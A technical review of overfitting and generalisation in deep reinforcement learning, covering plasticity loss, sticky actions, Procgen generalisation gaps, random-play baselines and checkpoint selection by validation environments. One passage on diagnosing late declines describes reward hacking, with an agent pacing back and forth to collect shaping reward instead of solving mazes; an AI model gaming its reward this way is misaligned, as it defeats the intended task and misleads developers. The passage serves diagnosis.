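An RL agent produces its own training data, which changes as the agent improves, whereas the examples in supervised learning usually stay fixed. Early in training, the agent sees only the first few metres of a level, and the predictions it learns from are mostly wrong. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) asked whether this early data has a lasting effect on the agent.

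They used an image classifier, because changing the data of an RL agent also changes how it explores. The classifier trained for 2,500 passes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For the first 1,000 passes, the researchers altered the training data in one of three ways:

- They began with a small fraction of the photographs and added the rest gradually.
- They began with wrong labels on every photograph and corrected them gradually.
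- They did the same, but drew the remaining wrong labels afresh in each pass.

The last 1,500 passes used the full set with correct labels. Final training accuracy was almost the same as without the alterations, but test accuracy was considerably lower and did not recover.

Igl and colleagues propose that a network tends to reuse features it already has, even if better ones are available. To test this, they trained classifiers for 700 passes on partly altered data, then for another 800 on the correct data. After the first 700 passes, they measured how useful the features were by retraining only the last layer on correct labels. Features that supported about 30% accuracy did little lasting harm, but those that supported about 60% markedly reduced final accuracy. The network apparently replaced nearly useless features but kept mediocre ones.

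Their remedy, called ITER (iterated relearning), follows from the observation that the damaged network still gives good outputs on its training data. It has four steps:

1. Train the agent by ordinary RL for a while.
2. Create a new network with random weights.
3. Train the new network to imitate the old one on current data, while also learning from reward.
4. Discard the old network, continue training with the new one, and repeat.

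In six Procgen games with 500 training levels each, ITER achieved a higher average test reward than PPO. In Climber it did so without raising training reward, as expected if the benefit came from better features. Lyle and colleagues later trained PPO agents on 10 levels per game, then copied each finished agent into a new network only once. The copies' generalisation gaps were no larger than the originals', and in several games the copies scored clearly better on new levels.

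These experiments explain why test performance can be permanently too low, but not why it would fall late in training. The classifiers reached a lower plateau and stayed there, so an earlier checkpoint would not have recovered the lost performance.

#### Loss of the ability to learn

A network that has trained for a long time can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call plasticity loss. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined it by training PPO agents for ten rounds in small mazes where a blue jewel adds 1 point and a red one subtracts 1. In one condition, each round replaced the 100 training mazes with 100 new ones from the same generator. Although they had already practised on similar mazes, agents that kept their weights ended the later rounds with less reward than agents whose weights the researchers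 reset to random values before each round. In another condition, each round added 100 mazes to the existing ones. Agents that kept their weights then benefited from earlier rounds, but they still generalised worse than agents that started afresh.

Juliani and Ash distinguish plasticity loss, a decline in an agent's ability to learn, from overfitting by its effect on training reward. An overfitting agent improves in training while getting worse elsewhere, whereas plasticity loss hurts training reward too, so restoring the ability to learn should improve both training and test reward. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, restored training reward, but it left test reward below that of an untreated agent when the researchers shuffled the image's pixels between rounds. The best results came from combining it with a method that slightly shrinks all the weights and adds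 a little random noise after every update.

Performance tended to be worse when weights were larger and when more units were "dead", meaning that they output zero whatever the input. This is only a correlation. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that many measurements track plasticity loss, but nobody has clearly identified its mechanism. Igl and colleagues doubt that lost flexibility explains their results, because their classifiers recovered well from nearly useless features. However, those classifiers had to adapt to only one change of data, while Juliani and Ash's agents faced nine.

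If an agent trained on a fixed set of mazes lost plasticity, its learning would most likely stall. It would be slow to learn what to do when it reached a new part of a maze, so training and test reward would both level off below what a fresh network could achieve. Plasticity loss would not by itself make the agent forget what it already knew.

### Telling memorisation from other late declines

To diagnose memorisation when test reward falls, the developer also needs to know how the reward, and the quality of the behaviour it is supposed to measure, changed in the training environments.

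| Reward in training environments | True quality in training environments | Reward in held-out environments | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises or holds | Rises or holds | Falls | Memorisation or narrow specialisation |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | Unstable optimisation |
| Rises | Falls | Often rises | Faulty reward |
| Stalls below what a fresh network reaches | Stalls | Stalls | Plasticity loss |

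*NFQ2.0* (2025) describes a decline in Cartpole that involved no held-out environments. In all five runs, the policy became noticeably worse at its training task after about 200 episodes. The learning curve looked somewhat like overfitting in supervised learning, so the experimenters used a form of early stopping and ended later runs at 200 episodes. Stopping early can be a sensible precaution, but memorising the training task cannot explain why an agent gets worse at it. In a related check, before attributing the losses in later rounds to plasticity, Juliani and Ash trained agents for longer on a single set of mazes and found no sign that performance collapsed on its own.

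These checks need the actual reward or success rate, because a network's loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) can be misleading. *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that in temporal-difference learning, the loss can rise while the agent is learning successfully, for example because it has reached unfamiliar states. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in robots that learn by imitating demonstrations, where one model's loss on held-out demonstrations rose from the first checkpoint onwards while the error in its actions fell.

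If the reward is faulty, test reward can rise even as the agent gets worse at the intended task. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as a policy maximising its reward through unexpected and undesired behaviour. Suppose a mouse earns a little reward for every step towards the cheese and loses nothing for stepping away. It can then earn more by walking back and forth than by eating the cheese. As it learns to do this, it solves fewer mazes, but its reward rises in both training and held-out mazes because the trick works in any maze. The developer would notice the problem by counting solved mazes, including those in the training set, and should then correct the reward, since holding out more mazes would not help.

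Poor results on new levels can also be a sign of too little practice. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained PPO agents to play Super Mario Bros. and tested them on 1,000 unseen levels, counting a level as won if any of ten attempts succeeded. Among agents given extra reward for killing enemies, one trained on 10,000 levels won 82.3% of the unseen levels, while one trained on 50,000 won 68.0%. Both trained for the same total number of steps, so the second had about a fifth as much practice on each level. Arimura and colleagues suggest that this was too little practice for a risky style of play. A low score on the training levels would support their explanation, but they report only scores on unseen levels.

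### How common is a real fall?

Judging by published curves, test reward levels off or keeps rising slowly more often than it falls. Farebrother and colleagues tested nine altered versions of four Atari games, and test reward rose and then fell prominently only in the two Freeway versions with heavy traffic. They suggest that the other games were too complex for this pattern to appear. In the maze study, the only falls were in a few agents with small training sets. The decline that Ghosh and colleagues reported for PPO in the Procgen game Maze also occurred with a small training set, of 50 levels.

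Recent evidence from simulated control is mixed. Usaratniwart and colleagues trained PPO on a single setting of each of four tasks, including Hopper, in which a one-legged robot must move forward. They then tested it with physical properties such as mass and friction scaled to between 0.1 and 3 times their usual values. Training reward held up over 30 million steps, while test reward improved early in all four tasks and then became unstable or stopped improving. In Hopper, an agent trained on 26 different settings finished with a test return of about 1,260, against 622 for the agent trained on one, so the difficulty of the altered physics does not fully explain the weaker result. As with Freeway, the tests covered a wider range of conditions than training did, so this is evidence about specialisation, not about memorising individual levels.

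Robot policies trained on larger collections of data mostly kept their gains as training continued. *EBench* (2026) tested several manipulation policies at four points between 25,000 and 200,000 training steps. All had a higher success rate on held-out tests at the last point than at the first, although one dipped in between, and stopping there would have missed its recovery. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* covers 20 combinations of model and amount of data. The final checkpoint's error on held-out actions was typically within 1% of the best checkpoint's, and never more than 5.3% above it. These policies learned by imitation, so the results show the effect of long training on such networks but not the effect of RL.

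Policies trained by imitation may still get worse with further training, however. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) trained robot policies on two separate sets of 200 demonstrations and kept another 600 for testing. As training continued, each policy's actions moved closer to the demonstrations in its own training set. Part of the held-out error also rose while training error fell, especially in situations with few similar training examples. Results also vary between runs for language models trained by RL. Test accuracy stayed level from step 100 to step 250 in *What Broke & Why* (2026), but began to drop before training accuracy had converged in one of the runs in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025).

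This evidence doesn't give a reliable rate for how often test reward falls. Many studies publish only final scores, which cannot reveal a decline, and those that publish curves often average several runs, which can hide a fall in one of them. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) reports on three PPO agents that were trained in a neural network's imitation of Cartpole and tested in the real Cartpole. Their mean score steadied after a brief drop, but the best agent kept improving while the worst got noticeably worse late in training.

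## How is overfitting detected and measured?

Measuring a fall in test reward requires a test set, which most Atari research lacked for years. Researchers instead added randomness to the game the agent had trained on, reasoning that an agent that had merely memorised the game would do badly once the game stopped repeating exactly. This method is easy and still common, but it detects only crude memorisation. Held-out levels are a more direct test, but the gap between training and test reward can be small because the agent learned almost nothing.

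### Randomness as a substitute for a test set

An Atari game always starts in the same state, and the same joystick commands always produce the same outcome. The simplest way to add randomness is a no-op start, where the agent does nothing for a random number of steps, usually up to 30. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) also used human starts, which place the agent at one of 100 points per game from a professional player's sessions. Both methods change only the beginning of an episode, and the rest of the game remains predictable, so an agent can still succeed with moves timed to the exact frame. *First return, then explore* (2020) points out that no human could reliably reproduce such moves.

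Sticky actions disturb the whole episode. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, defined them with a number $\varsigma$, the probability that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If the agent chooses $a_t$ at step $t$, the game executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma. \end{cases}$$

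They then ran three algorithms for 50 million frames per game, first in the ordinary games and then with $\varsigma = 0.25$. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes for two of them, DQN and Brute. Brute plays back commands without using the screen as input.

| Game | Brute, ordinary | Brute, sticky | DQN, ordinary | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
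| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, it lost about 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, while DQN never lost more than 11%. Sticky actions therefore distinguish a program that replays commands from one that responds to the screen. They can also expose some neural networks that rely on determinism. Machado and colleagues reproduce an earlier experiment in which a network trained in deterministic games did significantly worse under several kinds of mild randomness.

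No-op starts are a weaker test. Machado and colleagues note that programs like Brute still do well with them, and that no-op starts have no effect in Freeway. Even so, Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, reports that up to 30 no-ops remain the default in most Atari software. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, uses them.

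### Why added randomness misses memorised mazes

DQN's steady scores show that it was not replaying a list of commands, but it may have memorised the game in some other way. Zhang and colleagues could check for this in their mazes because they knew which agents had memorised and could compare their performance on new mazes. They tried sticky actions and random starting positions both during training, to prevent memorisation, and after training, to detect it.

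Neither sticky actions nor random starts prevented memorisation. Agents trained in the Basic mazes with either or both still earned nearly the maximum reward when the rewards were random and could only be memorised. In the Blocks mazes, combining the two methods made large numbers of random mazes harder to memorise, but in the Tunnel mazes it hardly changed training scores. Test scores improved somewhat, but serious overfitting remained. The agents also sampled their actions from the network's probabilities throughout training, and that randomness had not prevented memorisation either.

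To test whether these disturbances could reveal overfitting, the researchers had agents that had trained without them replay their training mazes with the disturbances added. If the method worked, agents that do badly in new mazes would score low in this test. In the Basic mazes, agents trained on 10 mazes did far worse in new mazes than agents trained on 10,000, but the two groups scored almost the same in their training mazes at every level of stickiness. In one training maze, an agent trained on only 10 Tunnel mazes collected 1.97 points before reaching the key, both with $\varsigma = 0.25$ and with $\varsigma = 0.99$.

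An agent can cope when the game ignores 99% of its choices because, under the definition above, the game carries out the choice from one step earlier instead. The maze looks much the same one step later, so the late command is usually still a good one. Zhang and colleagues also tried a harsher version in which the game repeats the last action it executed. At $\varsigma = 0.99$ every agent then stands still for almost the whole episode and fails, including those that generalise well, so the results did not distinguish the agents either.

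The two kinds of memory explain the difference from Brute. Brute's next command depends only on the commands before it, so after one unplanned move the remaining commands no longer match the state of the game. A network's action depends on what it observes. If a sticky action pushes the mouse one cell too far, the picture still identifies the maze, and the network has probably learned a suitable move for the neighbouring cell because its random choices took the mouse there during training. Sticky actions change the mouse's route but leave the walls, objects and rewards as they were in training.

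Random starts are a larger disturbance and catch some memorisation. They exposed the agent described earlier that got stuck in a corner, but not the one that had memorised random rewards. That agent had also learned to navigate, and random starts tested its navigation rather than its memory of which objects to collect.

The substitutes and the held-out mazes agreed when training sets were large enough for agents to generalise. With ordinary rewards, agents needed about 100 training levels in Basic mazes and more than 1,000 in Tunnel mazes. But without held-out mazes, a developer cannot know whether the training set is large enough, so Zhang and colleagues recommend separate training and test sets even for games that are already random. Cobbe and colleagues consider sticky actions a superficial remedy because the agent still encounters nearly the same states.

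### Measuring the gap on Procgen

Procgen makes it easy to supply held-out levels, since any unused seed gives a new one. Cobbe and colleagues proposed two versions of the measurement:

| | Hard levels | Easy levels |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels per game | 500 | 200 |
| Training steps | 200 million | 25 million |
| Approximate GPU time per game | 24 hours | 3 hours |

Training uses 500 levels because agents begin to generalise at around that number. The trained agent then plays levels from the game's full range of seeds, without further learning. The easy version is now the usual choice. The 2026 deep Q-learning paper uses it but separates training and test levels more strictly, training on levels 0 to 199 and testing only on levels from 200 upwards.

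Raw returns are hard to compare between games, because a perfect agent earns 10 in Maze and 40 in Bigfish. Cobbe and colleagues therefore rescale them:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

Here $R$ is the agent's average return, $R_{\min}$ is the return of an agent trained without seeing the screen, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return, or an estimate of it where it cannot be calculated. For Starpilot and Fruitbot, the estimate is the return PPO achieved after 8 billion steps. In the easy version of Maze, an agent that can't see the screen finds the cheese about half the time, so $R_{\min}$ is 5, while $R_{\max}$ is 10. An agent that finds the cheese in 80% of mazes therefore has a raw return of 8 and a normalised return of 0.6. The score for the whole suite is the mean normalised return over its 16 games.

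Rescaling also makes generalisation gaps comparable, but it removes something from them. Subtracting the normalised test return from the normalised training return gives

$$\frac{J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{test}}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

in which the subtracted $R_{\min}$ has cancelled out of the numerator. The normalised gap is therefore the same whether both returns are near the top of the scale or near the bottom. Someone who sees only the gap cannot tell whether the agent plays better than a blind one.

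### Comparison with random play

Keshari proposes measuring a random floor alongside every generalisation gap. The floor, which takes minutes to measure, is the average return of a policy that picks each of Procgen's 15 actions with equal probability, evaluated on the same levels and with the same code as the trained agent.

Keshari trained PPO on 200 easy levels of eight games for 8 million steps, with two network designs and three runs of each. Keshari then tested every final checkpoint for 384 episodes on training levels and 384 on levels from a held-out set of 100. The table gives averages over the six runs. The agent sampled its actions from the network's probabilities except in the last column, where it always took the most probable action.

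| Game | Training return | Held-out return | Gap | Random play, held-out | Most probable action, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 | 1.67 | 17.89 |
| Fruitbot | 24.10 | 22.89 | 1.22 | −2.66 | 25.79 |
| Bigfish | 4.40 | 2.82 | 1.58 | 0.84 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.02 | 3.28 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 | 1.17 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 1.69 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
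| Bossfight | 1.70 | 1.36 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 3.15 | 0.45 |

The gaps in Miner and Heist are almost equal, but the agents performed very differently on new levels. In Miner, the agent scored five times as much as random play, so it had learned a good deal that applied to those levels. In Heist, the agent completed about 29% of new levels, compared with about 32% for random play. Five of the eight agents were clearly better than random on new levels. Bigfish and Bossfight were inconclusive because the two network designs gave different results.

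An agent can have a gap near zero whether it has learned a lot or very little, as Starpilot and CoinRun show. The Starpilot agent scored eleven times as much as random play on new levels. The CoinRun agent also beat random play, but its return of 5.72 is close to the 5 that Cobbe and colleagues recorded for a blind agent. It had almost no gap because it had learned little beyond what an agent can do without seeing the game. Random play is a low standard in other games too. On the normalised scale, held-out scores in Bigfish, Bossfight and Dodgeball were all between −0.02 and 0.07. Keshari notes that the best constant action would be a stricter standard. In the Freeway experiments, for example, a chicken that only walked upwards earned 23 points in the default game.

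The floor can also show whether the two sets of levels were equally hard. Let $F_{\text{train}}$ and $F_{\text{test}}$ be the returns of random play on the two sets. The gap is then

$$(J_{\text{train}} - F_{\text{train}}) - (J_{\text{test}} - F_{\text{test}}) + (F_{\text{train}} - F_{\text{test}}).$$

The first two terms are the agent's gains over random play. The last term cannot come from overfitting, because a random policy has learned nothing. In Heist after 25 million steps, the gap of 3.94 is a gain of 3.40 on training levels, minus a gain of −0.15 on held-out levels, plus 0.39 because random play does better on the training levels. That 0.39 is small enough to be due to chance. Without this check, an easier test set could hide overfitting. Kirk and colleagues warn that a gap of zero does not guarantee good generalisation if the test set may be easier than the training set.

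Keshari trained agents for 25 million steps in three of the games. The gap widened in all three, but held-out return rose in one, fell in another and barely moved in the third.

| Game | Training return, 8M → 25M steps | Held-out return, 8M → 25M steps | Gap, 8M → 25M steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 18.12 → 29.98 | 18.35 → 27.87 | −0.23 → 2.11 |
| Fruitbot | 24.10 → 26.88 | 22.89 → 20.96 | 1.22 → 5.92 |
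| Heist | 4.42 → 6.94 | 2.88 → 3.00 | 1.54 → 3.94 |

Choosing the run with the smaller gap would have meant keeping the shorter run in every game and losing about a third of the held-out return in Starpilot. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of training length, because the longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16 and updated the network about 380 times instead of about 1,950.

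Keshari's agents were also fairly weak, with a mean normalised return of 0.19 on held-out levels after 8 million steps, partly because training was short. The Heist result may still be more general. Cobbe and colleagues published a held-out curve for easy Heist levels, and Keshari reads it as ending near 2, which is also close to random play.

### Sampled and most probable actions

A PPO network outputs a probability for each action, so a researcher has to decide how to choose actions during a test. Sampling from the probabilities tests the policy that PPO trained, while always taking the most probable action (greedy evaluation) tests a different policy with the same weights. The two policies behave almost identically when one action has almost all the probability. In many of Keshari's agents, the probability was spread widely across actions, and the choice of method had a large effect.

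The last column of the first Keshari table shows that neither rule is better in general. Greedy evaluation raised returns in Fruitbot but lowered them in CoinRun, Heist and Miner, and all six Miner runs fell below chance. Therefore, no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

Greedy evaluation can also make an agent appear to generalise better. In Heist after 8 million steps, the gap between training and held-out scores was 1.54 with sampling and 0.71 with greedy evaluation. The greedy gap was smaller only because the agent played worse than chance on both sets of levels. It scored 1.16 on training levels, where random play scored 3.54, and 0.45 on held-out levels, where random play scored 3.15.

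Keshari suggests two reasons why greedy play can be so poor. The first is that the agent may keep choosing an action whose probability is only slightly, and arbitrarily, higher than the others. The second is that several of Procgen's 15 actions often do the same thing, so the probability of a single move is split among them. In Miner, for example, three actions move the player left. If the network gives each of these a probability of 0.14 and gives "up" 0.20, left has 0.42 in total, but greedy evaluation goes up. To test the second explanation, Keshari added together the probabilities of equivalent actions before picking the largest total. Returns did not improve in Miner or Heist, and they stayed below chance. This favours the first explanation but does not prove it, because some actions are equivalent only in certain situations and Keshari's grouping left those separate.

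Duplicate actions also distort policy entropy, a common measure of whether training has finished. Entropy is $-\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$, where $p_a$ is the probability of action $a$. It is zero when one action is certain and highest, at $\ln 15 \approx 2.71$, when all 15 are equally likely. Some developers take high entropy as a sign that the agent has not yet learned. With a threshold of 2.0, agents in six of Keshari's eight games would fail this check, including those in Miner (2.09) and Fruitbot (2.08), which were far better than random. Between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from probability spread over actions with identical effects. Comparing the agent's return with that of random play is a more direct test of whether it has learned.

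### What published code measures

Keshari also examined the released evaluation code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven test on held-out levels, while the twelfth trains on the full range of levels and has no held-out evaluation. All eleven sample actions from their policy-gradient agents, such as PPO, but nine do so without an explicit choice in the evaluation code. Sampling is a reasonable default for PPO, but leaving it implicit means a reader may not learn whether a published gap was measured with sampled actions.

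Six of the eleven, including the original Procgen code, report a running average of recent test episodes that the agent plays while training continues. The network changes between those episodes, so the average covers several versions of the policy rather than a single checkpoint. If an agent's test return falls steadily from 9 to 5 over those versions, the reported figure will be about 7, although the final policy scores 5. If test return is rising, the figure will be too low. All six projects use the same kind of average for the training figure, so they measure both sides of the gap in the same way, and none of them trains on its held-out levels. Keshari did not measure how far these averages differ from the scores of fixed checkpoints, and does not claim that any published result is wrong.

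Machado and colleagues recommended reporting the average score over the last training episodes on Atari, because they wanted agents that keep learning and wanted unstable ones to score poorly. A running average suits that purpose, but early stopping requires a score for each saved set of weights, so that the developer knows which one to keep.

The choice of held-out levels can also affect the result. Unless the researcher fixes a seed, Procgen picks a different subset of levels each time the evaluation runs. When Keshari compared the two network designs on new Heist levels, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the designs were equally good) was 0.028 with one subset and 0.27 with another. A researcher who used only the first subset might have concluded that one design was better.

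A report of a generalisation gap should therefore state:

- the training return and the held-out return, as well as the difference between them;
- how many levels each figure covers, and the seeds that selected them;
- which checkpoint produced both figures;
- whether the agent sampled its actions or took the most probable one, with the same rule on both sets;
- the return of random play on both sets, from the same evaluation code;
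- the number of separate training runs, and the statistical test, chosen before anyone looked at the results.

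## How does a validation set of held-out environments choose a checkpoint?

A long training run can produce dozens of checkpoints, and the developer will use only one. Training reward is the easiest measure to choose by because training already produces it, but it tends to rise until the run ends, so a developer who relies on it will nearly always keep the last checkpoint. The score on validation environments can fall while training reward rises, so choosing by that score can select an earlier checkpoint.

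### Why training reward cannot choose

Once training reward reaches its maximum, it can no longer separate good checkpoints from poor ones. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, trained agents to solve equations one algebraic step at a time. A basic version solved every equation in its training set but only 31% of the test equations.

Training return can also point in the wrong direction, as Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found with simulated robots. They trained the robots in the standard simulator and then disturbed them in four ways. Three of these added random noise at every step, to the robot's observations, to its actions or to physical properties such as the wind. The fourth was a domain shift, which changed properties such as mass and friction for a whole episode.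 Their robustness score adds up the test returns as the disturbance grows:

$$\text{AUC}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta\sigma\, J_{\sigma_i}(\pi)$$

Here $J_{\sigma_i}(\pi)$ is the policy's average return at disturbance strength $\sigma_i$, and $\Delta\sigma$ is the step from one strength to the next. AUC stands for "area under the curve".

In Walker2d, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, training return and robustness rose together early in PPO training and then diverged. Zhao and colleagues then compared seven variants of PPO, which differed in features such as network size. The table gives the correlation between a variant's training return and its robustness.

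| Disturbance | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Pendulum | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | −0.760 | −0.203 | −0.946 | −0.132 | −0.033 |
| Action noise | −0.722 | −0.346 | −0.843 | −0.584 | −0.732 |
| Environment noise | −0.457 | −0.473 | −0.046 | −0.665 | 0.025 |
| Domain shift | −0.424 | −0.415 | −0.477 | −0.630 | 0.324 |

Eighteen of the 20 correlations are negative, so variants that did better in training were mostly less robust. Both exceptions come from the double pendulum, where the correlation was practically zero under environment noise and weakly positive under domain shift. With only seven variants, a correlation has to lie beyond about ±0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only three of the 20 do. The correlations in each column are also not independent evidence, because they share the same seven training returns. The table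 is good evidence that training return was a poor guide to robustness in these tasks, but weaker evidence that higher training return went with lower robustness. It also compares finished agents under disturbance, rather than checkpoints of one agent in new environments of the same kind.

Training returns are even harder to compare when the training conditions differ. PPO agents for Walker2d had a training return of 3,129 after training without noise and 2,695 after training with action noise of strength 0.2. In tests with the same amount of action noise, however, the agents trained with noise scored 3,044, against 2,096 for the others, and in tests without noise the two groups scored almost the same. The noise had lowered training return by making the training task harder, without making the agents worse.

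### The procedure, step by step

Researchers in supervised learning can take the mechanics of model selection for granted. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, remark that familiar ideas such as train and test splits are "either different or non-existent" in RL. The following version uses whole environments as the unit:

1. Divide the environments into a training set, a validation set and a test set, and check that no environment appears in more than one of them.
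2. Before training, fix the length of the run, the number of updates $k$ between checkpoints, the number of validation environments $m$ and the number of episodes $n$ in each. Also fix whether the agent samples its actions or takes the most probable one.
3. Train on the training set only, and save a checkpoint after every $k$ updates.
4. Let each checkpoint play $n$ episodes in each of the $m$ validation environments, without learning from them, and record its average return.
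5. Keep the checkpoint with the highest average.
6. Run that checkpoint on the test set once, and report the result.

In symbols, if $V_j$ is the validation score of checkpoint $j$, an estimate of its $J_{\text{val}}$, the chosen checkpoint is $j^* = \arg\max_j V_j$.

Step 6 uses the test set only once because a developer who dislikes the result and goes back for another checkpoint has turned the test set into a second validation set, and has nothing left to test on.

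Step 1 is difficult because different seeds can produce the same environment. In *RLiD*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to play games by picking each action from a labelled menu. One game was Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They split the puzzles by seed, then compared the boards and found that 246 of the 512 test seeds and 139 of the 256 validation seeds gave a starting board identical to one in the training pool. The boards measured only 6 by 6 squares and held one box, so the generator often produced duplicates. An agent could have memorised about half of the "unseen" puzzles. Comparing the environments' contents, rather than their seeds, would catch these duplicates.

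Validation must also not affect training. Many PPO implementations, including the one that Zhao and colleagues used, rescale observations by a running average of earlier ones. A checkpoint has to include that average, and validation episodes must not update it, or the agent will have learned something from the validation set. Evaluation can also alter later training if both use the same random number generator, as they did in some of the runs by Chen and colleagues, who have since given evaluation its own generator.

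### Stopping during the run or choosing after it

In the procedure above, training runs to its planned end and the developer chooses a checkpoint afterwards. Early stopping in the strict sense also uses the validation score to end the run. Training usually stops once a set number of evaluations in a row, called the patience, have failed to beat the best score so far, and the developer keeps the checkpoint that achieved that score.

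Suppose that six successive checkpoints would have these validation scores:

| Evaluation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation score | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Evaluations since the best score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With a patience of 2, training stops after the fifth evaluation and the developer keeps checkpoint 3, which scored 0.58. A developer who completes the run keeps checkpoint 6, which scores 0.61. Stopping early saves the computing time that later updates would have taken, but the developer cannot know whether they would have produced a better checkpoint.

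Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, measured that price in supervised classification. They trained small networks on 26 sets of tabular data for 20,000 passes each, and a larger network on two collections of images. They recorded the validation and test scores after every pass, then worked out where a patience of 20 passes would have ended each run. Both methods therefore chose from the same sequence of checkpoints. Their measure is the share of achievable performance that the choice lost:

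$$\Delta = \frac{M^{*} - M_{\text{chosen}}}{M^{*}},$$

where $M_{\text{chosen}}$ is the chosen checkpoint's test score and $M^{*}$ is the best test score of any checkpoint in the full run.

They also varied the score used to choose the checkpoint. It was either the metric the developer cares about, such as accuracy or macro-F1 (which gives rare and common classes equal weight), or a loss such as cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the network gives to the right answers. The table reports the 95th percentile of $\Delta$ for networks trained with cross-entropy, so 5% of those runs lost more than the value shown.

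| Data and target metric | Score used on the validation set | Choosing after the full run | Patience of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, macro-F1 | Macro-F1 | 0.171 | 0.434 |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | Cross-entropy | 0.312 | 0.335 |
| Tabular, accuracy | Accuracy | 0.104 | 0.198 |
| Tabular, accuracy | Cross-entropy | 0.125 | 0.171 |
| Images, accuracy | Accuracy | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Images, accuracy | Cross-entropy | 0.183 | 0.183 |

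On tabular data, choosing a checkpoint by the target metric lost less than choosing by cross-entropy after a full run, but more when training stopped early under a patience rule. On images, the target metric was far better under both methods, at least for networks trained with cross-entropy. For image networks trained with another loss, the 95th percentile for macro-F1 rose from 0.037 to 0.972 when macro-F1 was also used to decide when to stop. Apicella and colleagues conclude that no single validation score is best, and that a score that ranks checkpoints well after a full run may be a bad guide to when to stop training.

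The reversal may have occurred because accuracy and macro-F1 change only when an example's predicted class changes, so they can stay flat while the network slowly improves, whereas cross-entropy falls with every small gain in the correct class's probability. The patience was also only twenty passes, a thousandth of the full run, so a brief flat stretch was enough to end training. The study used no other patience value, so its results don't show how much of the loss a longer one would have avoided.

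Apicella and colleagues tested no RL agents, but an agent's success rate, like accuracy, can stay flat while the agent improves. A mouse that gets closer to the cheese without reaching it still scores zero. A flat stretch may have ended one of O'Keeffe's five training runs with the full method too soon. The run stopped at 1.95 million of its 3 million steps, before the agent had properly learned the equations that need a change of variables. It solved 47% of the test equations, while the other four averaged about 87%. More training might have helped, although in a separate group of eight runs, three were still failing after 5 million steps.

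For these reasons it is safer to complete the planned run when there is enough computing time, and to use patience only to save computing time, with a generous setting. Similarly, Prechelt's slower stopping rules gave slightly better generalisation but made training much longer. Patterson and colleagues advise anyone tuning an algorithm's settings to check whether the best value lies at the edge of the range they tried, since a better one may lie beyond it. The same check makes sense for checkpoints, because if the last one scores best on the validation set, the run may have been too short.

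### How many environments and how many episodes

A validation score is an estimate, and its error has two sources. Some environments are easier than others, so a small set can be easier or harder than average. And the same checkpoint may succeed in one episode and fail in the next, even in the same environment. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the checkpoint's expected return between environments, and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance between episodes within an environment. The variance of the validation score is then

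$$\text{Var}(V) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}.$$

The number of episodes per environment, $n$, appears only in the second term. Repeating a hard maze fifty times gives a very precise estimate of how the agent does in that maze, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from having sampled a hard maze.

Take an agent that solves 60% of mazes on average, with $\sigma_b^2 = 0.09$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.15$. A between-maze variance of 0.09 means that the success rate typically differs from maze to maze by about 0.3. The developer can afford 1,000 episodes per checkpoint. Spread over 20 mazes with 50 episodes each, they give a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of

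$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{20} + \frac{0.15}{1000}} \approx 0.068,$$

and spread over 100 mazes with 10 episodes each, they give

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{100} + \frac{0.15}{1000}} \approx 0.032.$$

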